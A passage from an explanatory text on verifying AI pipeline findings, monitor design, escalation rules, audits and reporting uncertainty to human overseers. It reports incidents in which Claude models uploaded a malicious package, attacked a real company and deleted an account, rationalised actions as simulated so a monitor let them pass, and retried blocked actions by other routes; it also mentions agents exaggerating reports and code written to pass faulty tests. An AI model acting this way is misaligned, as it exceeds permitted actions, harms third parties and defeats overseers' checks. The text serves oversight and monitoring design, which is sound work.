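Suppose 70 of 100 findings are true, and the verifier accepts 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It passes 66.5 true findings and 6 false ones on average, so about 92% of what passes is true. If the verifier shares the producer's blind spots and accepts 60% of the false findings, 18 of them pass and the share falls to about 79%. The table compares these cases with two other arrangements:

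| Arrangement | True findings passed | False findings passed | Share of passed findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Verifier that accepts 20% of false findings | 66.5 | 6 | 92% |
| Verifier that accepts 60% of false findings | 66.5 | 18 | 79% |
| Two independent verifiers, both of which must accept | 63.2 | 1.2 | 98% |
| One verifier, with up to five submissions per finding | 70 | 20.2 | 78% |

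The first verifier in the table would have to accept fewer than about 12% of false findings for 95% of the findings it passes to be true. Adding a second verifier is an easier way to reach 95%, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. If the two always reach the same verdict, the share of true findings stays at 92%.

In the common design described in the last row, the orchestrator returns a rejected finding to the producer, which revises it until a version passes. If the verifier judges each version of a false finding independently, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The check then loses most of its benefit, even though the verifier is as accurate as before. A resubmission should therefore include new evidence, and the verifier's report should state how many earlier versions it rejected.

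The share of passed findings that are true also depends on the producer's accuracy. If only 30 of 100 findings are true, the verifier that accepts 20% of false findings passes 28.5 true and 14 false ones, so the share is only 67%. A developer who moves the pipeline to harder units therefore can't assume the 92% still holds.

The developer has to measure the two acceptance rates on findings already known to be true or false. Planted errors are one source, but small samples give only rough estimates. If a verifier accepts 6 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 8% to 39%. In the example, the share of true findings among those passed could then be anywhere from 85% to 97%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the producer's own.

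### How reliable model judges are

Few pipeline results come with a formal proof or a complete test suite, so developers often ask a second model to judge them. Fan and colleagues tested the simplest version of this, in which one copy of Qwen3-8B answered a question and another reviewed the answer, with no additional training for either. Review didn't improve accuracy, which went from 62.0% to 60.6% on logic questions and from 60.4% to 60.2% on mathematics.

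The reviewer's confidence in the final answer was still somewhat informative. Training improved it considerably:

| Reviewer | Logic: Brier / AUROC | Mathematics: Brier / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.30 / 0.72 | 0.36 / 0.77 |
| Trained on the task | 0.23 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.81 |
| Trained on the task and on confidence | 0.15 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.89 |

An untrained reviewer's probabilities were worse than always answering 50%, but they ranked answers fairly well. This suggests using such a reviewer to decide what to check next, and fitting a correction to its probabilities before comparing them with a threshold.

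Results described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, support the same conclusion. In the study of 20 communicating agents, the separate judge was worse calibrated than a vote count. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers greatly overrated finished patches. In *E-valuator*, recalibration alone did not control a monitor's false alarms.

Judges do better when the fault is visible in what they read. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, because code written to pass a faulty test looks different from a genuine solution. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, GPT-4o missed about half of the planted errors once later agents had turned them into polished conclusions. A developer can therefore infer little about how often a judge will accept one kind of fault from how often it accepts another.

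A judge that runs on the same model as the producer might favour that model's work, but the evidence is mixed. In Kaddour and colleagues' comparison, both models preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's patches to Gemini's, which may partly reflect quality, since GPT solved more of the tasks. The comparison covered only 25 tasks and two models, so other pairs might still show favouritism.

A judge that doesn't favour the proposer can still share its blind spots. If both tend to treat the most active passages as typical, the judge will approve the hypothesis. Building the judge on a different model helps somewhat, but letting it run an experiment helps more, because the experiment provides evidence that neither model had.

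Developers can measure how much a judge's errors depend on the producer by collecting false findings from two producers and comparing the share the judge accepts from each. If it accepts 60% of the false findings from a producer that runs on the judge's own model and 20% from a producer that runs on another, the pipeline should pair the judge with the second producer. The two sets of findings need to be about equally hard to check, or the comparison will reflect difficulty instead.

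### What a verifier should see

A judge needs the task, the criterion for a correct answer and the original evidence. It is less clear whether the judge should also see the producer's account. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, described earlier, includes a direct test of this. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the recorded runs. The monitor is a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter.

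In the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

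The incident with the internal research model showed the opposite. The monitor would have caught it, but only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged nothing when given only the messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic suggests that this record alone may not have made the harm clear.

Neither view is enough on its own, because the reasoning can contain an admission that appears nowhere else, but it can also contain an excuse that leads the verifier to abandon a correct judgement. A pipeline could run the judge on both views and escalate a result if the judge flags a concern in either. This would have caught both incidents, but it would also add false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs in each view, the combination flags up to 4%. The 50% figure for Mythos 5 is only useful if the monitor flags far fewer actions when it reads harmless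 runs in the same way.

Removing too much context can make a verifier flag permitted actions. Anthropic also tested classifiers designed to block offensive cyber activity, which flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of three incidents, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The exercises consisted of permitted attacks, which these classifiers couldn't distinguish from unauthorised ones. Another monitor, built into the coding tool Claude Code, had instructions not to block intended exercises. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because the internal model's run looked like an ordinary exercise. The verifier needs to know which actions the task permits, preferably from the developer rather than the agent.

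For findings about units, one judge could see only the developer's criterion, the tester's test sentences and the raw activity values, and give a probability. A fresh copy of the judge could then see the full report, including the tester's reasoning, confidence and list of unchecked items, and give its own probability. The software should record both. Having a single judge answer before and after reading the report is probably less safe, since downstream agents in Gong and colleagues' tests copied wrong drafts even after answering alone. If the first judge gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.9, someone should check whether the report's evidence or only its confident wording accounts for the large difference.

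Hiding the producer's confidence can make a reviewer's probability estimates worse. When Fan and colleagues hid it from a trained mathematics reviewer, accuracy hardly changed, but the reviewer's Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Replacing the producer's confidence with random figures raised the score to 0.26. This reviewer had learned to use the producer's confidence, so hiding it might affect an untrained reviewer less. Still, the result suggests letting reviewers use the producer's confidence in their final estimate, while basing their judgement of the work on the evidence.

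### When to escalate

A result that passes a cheap check may still deserve a more expensive one. The earlier choice between accepting a finding and reviewing it follows a general rule. Write c for the calibrated probability that a finding is correct, L for the loss if a wrong finding is passed on, and R for the cost of a review. Accepting the finding carries an expected loss of (1 − c)L. If a review always finds and fixes an error, the pipeline should escalate when

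(1 − c) · L > R, or c < 1 − R/L

If an error carries a loss of 20 and the review cost is 2, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 2/20 = 90%. Lin and colleagues connect such rules to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide.

The rule depends on the probability being right. Suppose a stage reports findings at 95% but only 75% of them are correct. The pipeline accepts each one with an apparent expected loss of 1, while the true expected loss is 0.25 × 20 = 5. A review would have cost 2, so the overconfidence wastes 3 per finding. Over 100 findings, the loss is 500 instead of the 200 that reviewing all of them would have cost. Other errors in the figure matter less:

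| Stated confidence | Share that is correct | Decision | Expected loss | Loss with the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 75% | Accept | 5 | 2 |
| 95% | 91% | Accept | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 95% | Review | 2 | 1 |

Miscalibration does harm here only when it moves a finding across the threshold. A developer with a fixed threshold should therefore check accuracy just above and well above it, as well as the ECE, which averages over the whole range. In this example, underconfidence can waste at most 2 per finding, through an unnecessary review, while overconfidence can waste up to 18 if every accepted finding is wrong.

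Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share d of them, a review saves (1 − c) · d · L on average, and the threshold becomes

c < 1 − R / (d · L)

For a reviewer who catches half the errors, the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 80%, so a weaker reviewer is worth consulting less often. Lin and colleagues describe learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to hand to an expert, and that calculation also includes the expert's error rate. The formula still leaves out the harm a reviewer does by overturning correct findings.

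The loss from an error depends on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a later stage would catch a wrong finding 70% of the time, reducing the loss from 20 to the 3 needed for repair. The expected loss from an error is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.1, and the threshold with a perfect reviewer falls to about 75%. An entry in the developer's notes could be such a case. If the developer is about to switch on an alarm for medical advice and an error would cause a loss of 200, the threshold rises to 99%.

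A check on an irreversible action has to run before the action does. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and deleted a user's account. Anthropic's offline monitor would have flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack, but only afterwards, too late to prevent the deletion. The Claude Code monitor, which assesses each action before it happens, would have denied 55% of them.

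**Whether stepping in would help.** A high chance of failure doesn't by itself justify an intervention. Lin and colleagues define the relevant quantity, the intervention advantage, as the gain from intervening now instead of continuing. With U for the value of the outcome and h for the history so far, it can be written as

A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

where the value of the outcome already includes the cost of the intervention. Two runs can be equally likely to fail while only one of them can still recover. If the tester has read the wrong layer but has most of its compute left, restarting is worthwhile. If it has spent the budget, the same warning comes too late, and the best course may be to report the failure.

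The rechecking experiment by Fan and colleagues, described earlier, shows how small this advantage can be. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of answers rechecked gives the net number of extra correct answers per 100 rechecks:

| Share rechecked | Sequential hand-off, least confident | Sequential hand-off, random | Report fusion, least confident | Report fusion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
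| 5% | 3.0 | −0.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 3.7 | −0.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 3.7 | −0.9 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Confidence was a good guide to which answers to recheck, but even among the answers most likely to be wrong, fewer than 5 in 100 rechecks produced a net correction. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 20 and a review as a loss of 2, then 3.7 corrections per 100 rechecks save 0.74 per recheck, well below the loss from the review itself. The basic rule would have triggered a recheck of every answer below 90% confidence, because it assumes that a review fixes the error.

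When the available review rarely helps, withholding low-confidence answers can be better. Fan and colleagues found that the most confident fifth of answers were right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 59% to 79% for all answers. Withholding works only if the developer can do without the withheld answers or send them to a better reviewer.

An intervention's value also depends on how the agent responds. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with the Claude Code monitor, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route, and the monitor blocked it again. A single denial is therefore a weak remedy for some models. Claude Code prompts the user for approval after three denials in a row, which prevents the agent from trying until something passes.

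### Where to place checks on a limited budget

A developer who can't check everything can rank the possible checks by how much loss each one prevents per hour:

value per hour = P(error) · loss if it passes · share of errors caught / hours needed

The loss should include everything that depends on the result. In OpenAI's release, one sign error brought down three papers, so checking the shared construction first would have protected all of them. In the running example, with invented figures, the developer's options might look like this:

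| Check | Chance of an error | Loss if it passes | Share caught | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with the tester's report | 0.20 | 20 | 90% | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| Confirm which layer the shared activity file comes from | 0.05 | 100 | 95% | 1 | 4.8 |
| Test the hypothesis for unit 47 again | 0.64 | 10 | 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Test the hypothesis for unit 12 again | 0.05 | 10 | 50% | 2 | 0.1 |

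With three and a half hours, the developer would do the first three checks. The layer check ranks above unit 47 because every test depends on the file, even though an error there is much less likely. If the developer had ranked by confidence alone, unit 47 would have come first, and the layer check might have been missed because shared files seldom have a confidence figure.

Early checks keep later stages from working on a wrong result, and they catch errors before rewriting hides them. Late checks cover more because they also catch mistakes made along the way. A pipeline of three agents could reasonably use a quick automatic check at every hand-off, a stronger check on anything that several later results use, and a final check before any irreversible action.

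Checks that use little compute can also filter cases for checks that use more. Anthropic used this approach to look for further incidents among roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. A Claude model then reviewed those transcripts and found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

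Cases that a filter misses never reach the better check that follows it. If the filter lets through 95% of the serious cases and the reviewer recognises 80% of those, together they find only 76%. In Anthropic's first investigation, an agent-based search selected about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, but it missed a set that also qualified. The fourth incident was in that set, and the company found it only while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. The filter therefore needs testing as much as the reviewer does.

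### Random audits

An escalation rule also determines which outcomes the developer learns. If people review only findings below 90%, nobody finds out how often those above 90% are wrong, and the overconfident stage in the earlier example could keep reporting 95% indefinitely. Selective feedback caused a similar problem in Armstrong's tests. The remedy is to check a random sample of the findings the pipeline would otherwise accept.

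Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 findings. It escalates 200 of them, and reviewers find that 80 are wrong. It accepts the other 800, but the software picks 40 of these at random for an audit, which finds 4 errors. Simply pooling the checked findings gives an error rate of 84 out of 240, or 35%. That is far too high, because people checked every doubtful finding but only one in 20 of the others. Each audited finding should count 20 times:

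estimated error rate = (80 + 4 × 20) / (200 + 40 × 20) = 160 / 1,000 = 16%

The same weights work for the Brier score and the ECE. Without the audit, the developer would know of 80 errors but have no estimate of the roughly 80 that passed. The audit's estimate is rough, since 4 errors in 40 are compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 24%.

However, even a small audit can detect serious overconfidence. Suppose the developer audits 40 findings that a stage reported at 95% confidence and investigates if at least 6 are wrong. The chance of finding that many errors is about 1% if the stage is calibrated and about 96% if it is right only 75% of the time. At a cost of 2 per review, the audit costs 80, while the undetected overconfidence in the earlier example wasted 300 for every 100 findings. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% would take a much larger sample.

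Rejected findings need auditing too. In the verifier example, 3.5 of the 27.5 rejected findings were true, and a developer who checks only accepted findings will never see them. By sampling both accepted and rejected findings, the developer can estimate what share of true and false findings the verifier accepts, and notice when a change of model alters those rates.

Audits can also support honest reporting if training penalises the false claims they find. In the earlier example, an acceptance bonus of 0.04 gave the tester a reason to exaggerate. If a random audit reaches 5% of its reports and always catches a false claim, a penalty of more than 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 outweighs the bonus on average. This works only if the agent can't predict which reports the software will audit. Penalties work better for claims about completed work, which someone can check against the log, than for a single probability,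 which one outcome can't prove false.

The audit should use a stronger check than the routine one. If the same model judges the findings and audits its own verdicts, it will confirm the errors it missed the first time, and the pipeline's measured accuracy will be higher than its true accuracy. In the running example, the developer could rerun a few audited tests with separately written code and inspect the units' activity on the raw sentences. Those cases would also serve as known answers for testing the automated judge.

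## Reporting uncertainty to human overseers

A program that receives a confidence of 0.7 compares it with a threshold and responds the same way every time. A person reading a pipeline's final report also reacts to its length, its tone, how quickly it arrived and what they already think of the system. Few of these cues reveal whether the finding is right. But a person can also notice problems that a threshold check can't detect, for example that the alarm has to ignore recipes and the finding doesn't show whether it will.

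### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is correct from its explanation. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The models' confidence varied widely across the questions, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

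With the models' ordinary explanations, readers overestimated accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than other readers.

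In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Readers were more confident in long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help them find errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

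Readers gave their lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the estimates for answers where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. This narrowed the gap between readers and models in calibration and discrimination.

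However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help a reader who has nothing better to replace it with. The developer in the running example has other options, because they can order another test or wait.

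In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found that confidence labels on AI advice helped people much more when the labels matched whether the advice was right. The 184 participants solved logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched (high and right, or low and wrong) and by 2 points when it was reversed. A real system can't always match its labels to whether its advice is right, so 20 points is closer to an upper limit than to the gain a calibrated pipeline would achieve.

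### How advice affects the willingness to withhold judgement

Sometimes the right response to a report is to leave the question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do so. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

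In the first experiment, people withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult the model. Across the conditions without money at stake, access to the model lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. The effect on withheld answers was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically.

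Money helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more than 50% likely to be right:

| With money at stake | Withheld | Correct | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | Loss of 3 cents |
| AI available | 8% | 16% | 76% | Loss of 36 cents |

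These experiments don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. It is sensible to follow advice that is usually right, and newer models often answered most of the six questions correctly. IBM Think notes that the study also did not test whether uncertainty labels, source links or competing answers would help. The study does suggest that a summary should list "not yet known" as a possible conclusion, because readers who are given an answer rarely reach that conclusion on their own.

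In a related experiment on "cognitive surrender", 359 participants followed a chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. If a human reviewer accepted true and false findings at these rates, and 70 of 100 findings were true, the reviewer would pass about 65 true and 24 false ones. This would raise the share of true findings only from 70% to 73%. Trained reviewers with access to the evidence should do better, but pipeline designers can't assume that a person's approval is a strong check without measuring it.

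### Speed and reputation

People also infer confidence from behaviour. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a pattern, then rate how confident the agent seemed. Participants rated agents as more confident when they chose faster. They also rated a robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 on average and another person's at 46, although software generated both agents' behaviour in the same way. The difference also appeared in a general knowledge task, but not clearly when the agents judged emotions in faces.

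The last of their seven experiments tested reputation. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but participants still thought the one with the better past record was more confident. A developer who moves a pipeline to harder units could make the same mistake, reading too much confidence into new reports because the pipeline did well before.

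WSN (2026) reports a New York University experiment in which 240 people rated slower chatbot answers as more useful and intelligent than faster ones with the same text. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a quick answer can seem confident and a slow one thoughtful. In a pipeline, the delay may only reflect server load or a repeated tool call. Delivering summaries in batches would remove this cue, and a recent track record on similar findings would give the developer a better basis for judgment than a general impression.

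### Words, numbers, ranges and lists

The simplest way to express doubt is a word such as "likely", but people interpret these words very differently. Adam Kucharski collected estimates for 19 phrases in an online quiz, and Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the answers of 5,174 people:

| Phrase | Median | Range that covers the middle 80% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 99% |
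| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% to 50% |

In British intelligence reports, "realistic possibility" officially means a 40% to 50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. More than half of the quiz participants put it at 60% or higher. The participants were mostly well-educated native English speakers, so answers from a more varied group might differ even more.

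Language models also use expressions of uncertainty differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human interpretations of 115 such expressions and compared them with how models use them. Models often used words such as "possible" when they were much more certain than a person using the same word would be. On one set of school mathematics problems, ranking GPT-4o's answers by the human meanings of its phrases did worse than chance.

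One remedy is to assign each phrase a number based on how often the model's answers were right when it used that phrase. In a simple version, if 55% of the findings that the summariser called "likely" were correct, a developer can have the software print "55%" beside the word.

Intelligence agencies and scientific bodies have tried to standardize probability words by giving each one a numerical range. In 1964 Sherman Kent of the CIA proposed a scale on which "almost certain" meant 87% to 99%, according to the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*. The current American intelligence standard, ICD 203, has seven steps, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale. But the scales differ, so "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% under ICD 203 and less than 10% for the IPCC. The IPCC's terms also overlap, since "likely" covers everything above 66% and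 "very likely" covers everything from 90% up.

A fixed scale helps only if readers see it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range the writers meant by each phrase. With words alone, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66%. Putting the scale behind a link or in a pop-up note made little difference, and in an earlier study the paper cites, people opened a linked scale only one time in eight. Even 66% is modest, given that these readers had the correct range in front of them.

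Each format suits a different purpose:

| Format | Example | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 70% | Comparing findings and checking them against outcomes | Looks precise even when it has little basis |
| Phrase | Likely | Quick reading | Means different things to different readers |
| Range | Active on 70% to 94% of dosage sentences | Measurements from a small sample | Readers may not know what the range covers |
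| Ranked list of doubts | Recipes first, then other measurements | Deciding what to do next | Depends on who ranks the doubts |

The range in the table is the 95% confidence interval for the tester's result of 34 out of 40. It shows how far the measured rate could be off because the sample is small. A range around the probability that a claim is correct, such as "50% to 90%", is harder to use. The expected loss depends only on the average probability, so if the average is 70%, the developer should make the same choice as with a plain "70%". The width matters only as a sign that more evidence could change the figure.

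For most findings, the best combination is probably a number with a phrase beside it and a short list of doubts. Experiments support the number and phrase, but the case for the list rests mainly on reasoning, because Fregosi, Steyvers, Wintle and their colleagues did not test ranked lists. For long answers, *U-Lens* (2026) helps readers find the uncertain passages, evaluate them and decide how to respond.

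### Choosing which doubts to show

A pipeline with ten stages that each flag five doubts produces 50 flags for one finding. Better confidence figures would reduce this number only to a limited extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a 2026 paper, reports that AUROC is typically between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, lowering a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding more than half of its correct answers.

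Suppose a pipeline flags those answers for a person instead of discarding them. Out of 100 findings, 75 are correct and 25 are wrong. To leave an error rate of 5% among the unflagged findings, the pipeline has to flag at least 37 correct findings and about 23 wrong ones. The person receives about 60 flags, most of them false alarms.

Showing every doubt keeps the record complete, but a busy reader will skim it and may miss the one that matters. A long list could even be reassuring, since longer explanations made Steyvers and colleagues' readers more confident. Showing only the final figure is quick to read but, as with hand-offs between agents, doesn't help the developer choose a remedy. A third option is to show only the doubts that could change the decision, ranked by

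value of showing a doubt = P(resolving it changes the decision) · loss avoided if it does − cost of reading and resolving it

This ranking depends on what the developer wants to do. In the running example, the most conspicuous problem is the crashed switching-off experiment. But an alarm only reads the unit's activity, so it can work even if the rest of the model makes no use of the unit. If the developer instead wanted to switch the unit off to stop the model from giving dosage advice, the missing experiment would be the most important doubt:

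| Doubt | Could it change the decision about an alarm? | Could it change the decision about switching the unit off? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit was active on 9 of 40 recipe sentences | Yes, because of false alarms | Yes, because recipe answers might get worse |
| Nobody has tested other measurements, such as distances | Yes, because of false alarms | Yes, for the same reason as recipes |
| The switching-off experiment crashed | No | Yes, because the effect is unknown |
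| Two of the 40 dosage sentences are nearly identical | Hardly | Hardly |

A summary that leaves out minor doubts can hide a large combined risk. Ten independent doubts that each have a 3% chance of changing the decision may all fall below the cut-off, but the chance that at least one of them would change it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The summary should therefore give the number of omitted doubts and the chance that at least one would change the decision. It should also link to the full list, but few readers will open it, so the summary itself should include anything that could change the decision on its own.

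Letting the summariser alone decide what to leave out is also a poor choice, since agents often fail to mention gaps in their work. Software could follow a fixed rule that always includes certain kinds of doubt recorded in the hand-off reports, such as a missing test of the main claim. The developer could then check a random sample of the omitted doubts to see whether any should have been shown.

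### Two summaries of the same finding

A poor summary for the developer might read:

> The unit probably detects drug dosages. In testing, it responded strongly and consistently across a range of examples, though the analysis has some limitations.

This summary overstates the finding and drops the recipes and the crashed experiment, as in the earlier examples of rewriting. Its last sentence would fit any report, so it gives the developer no reason to act differently.

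A better version, with an invented track record and time estimate, could read:

> The unit was active on 34 of 40 sentences with drug dosages and on 9 of 40 with recipe quantities. The chance that this pattern holds on new sentences (at least 75% of dosages and at most 35% of recipes) is about 70%. Of the last 40 findings reported at this level, 27 were correct. We don't yet know whether the unit is suitable as an alarm, but two questions could decide this. The first is whether the alarm must ignore recipes. If users write ten recipe sentences for every dosage sentence, nearly three in four alarms will be false. The second is whether the unit responds to other measurements, such as distances. Nobody has tested this, and a test with 40 sentences would take about an hour. The experiment that switches the unit off crashed, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses the unit when it writes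 about dosages, but this does not affect an alarm. The full report lists four smaller doubts, which together have about a 5% chance of changing the decision.

The figure of three in four follows from the tester's results. For every dosage sentence, the alarm would go off correctly 0.85 times and falsely 10 × 0.225 = 2.25 times because of recipes, so 2.25 of every 3.1 alarms would be false. A probability of 70% does not show this, because the alarm can be useless even if the finding is correct. Only the developer knows how common recipes will be, so the summary includes this as a question for them.

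The better version is also much longer, and the length alone could make readers more confident. To test this the way Steyvers and colleagues did, the developer could show coworkers both kinds of summary for findings already known to be right or wrong, ask for the probability that each finding is right, and compare the AUROC and ECE of their estimates for each kind.

### What developers' rules and EU law require

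OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, similarly says that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to be calibrated, to acknowledge when they don't know something, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also asks them to be honest about what they did and did not do, which covers the overclaiming described earlier. Both documents state aims for training, but neither sets a maximum calibration error that an outsider could check.

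The EU AI Act is binding, but its relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that its overseers can interpret, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

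The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it probably would not cover the pipeline in the running example. Even for high-risk systems, the accuracy requirement applies to the system as a whole, and providers don't have to give a confidence figure for each result. A provider could state in the instructions that findings are correct 70% of the time and still send an overseer the poor summary above.
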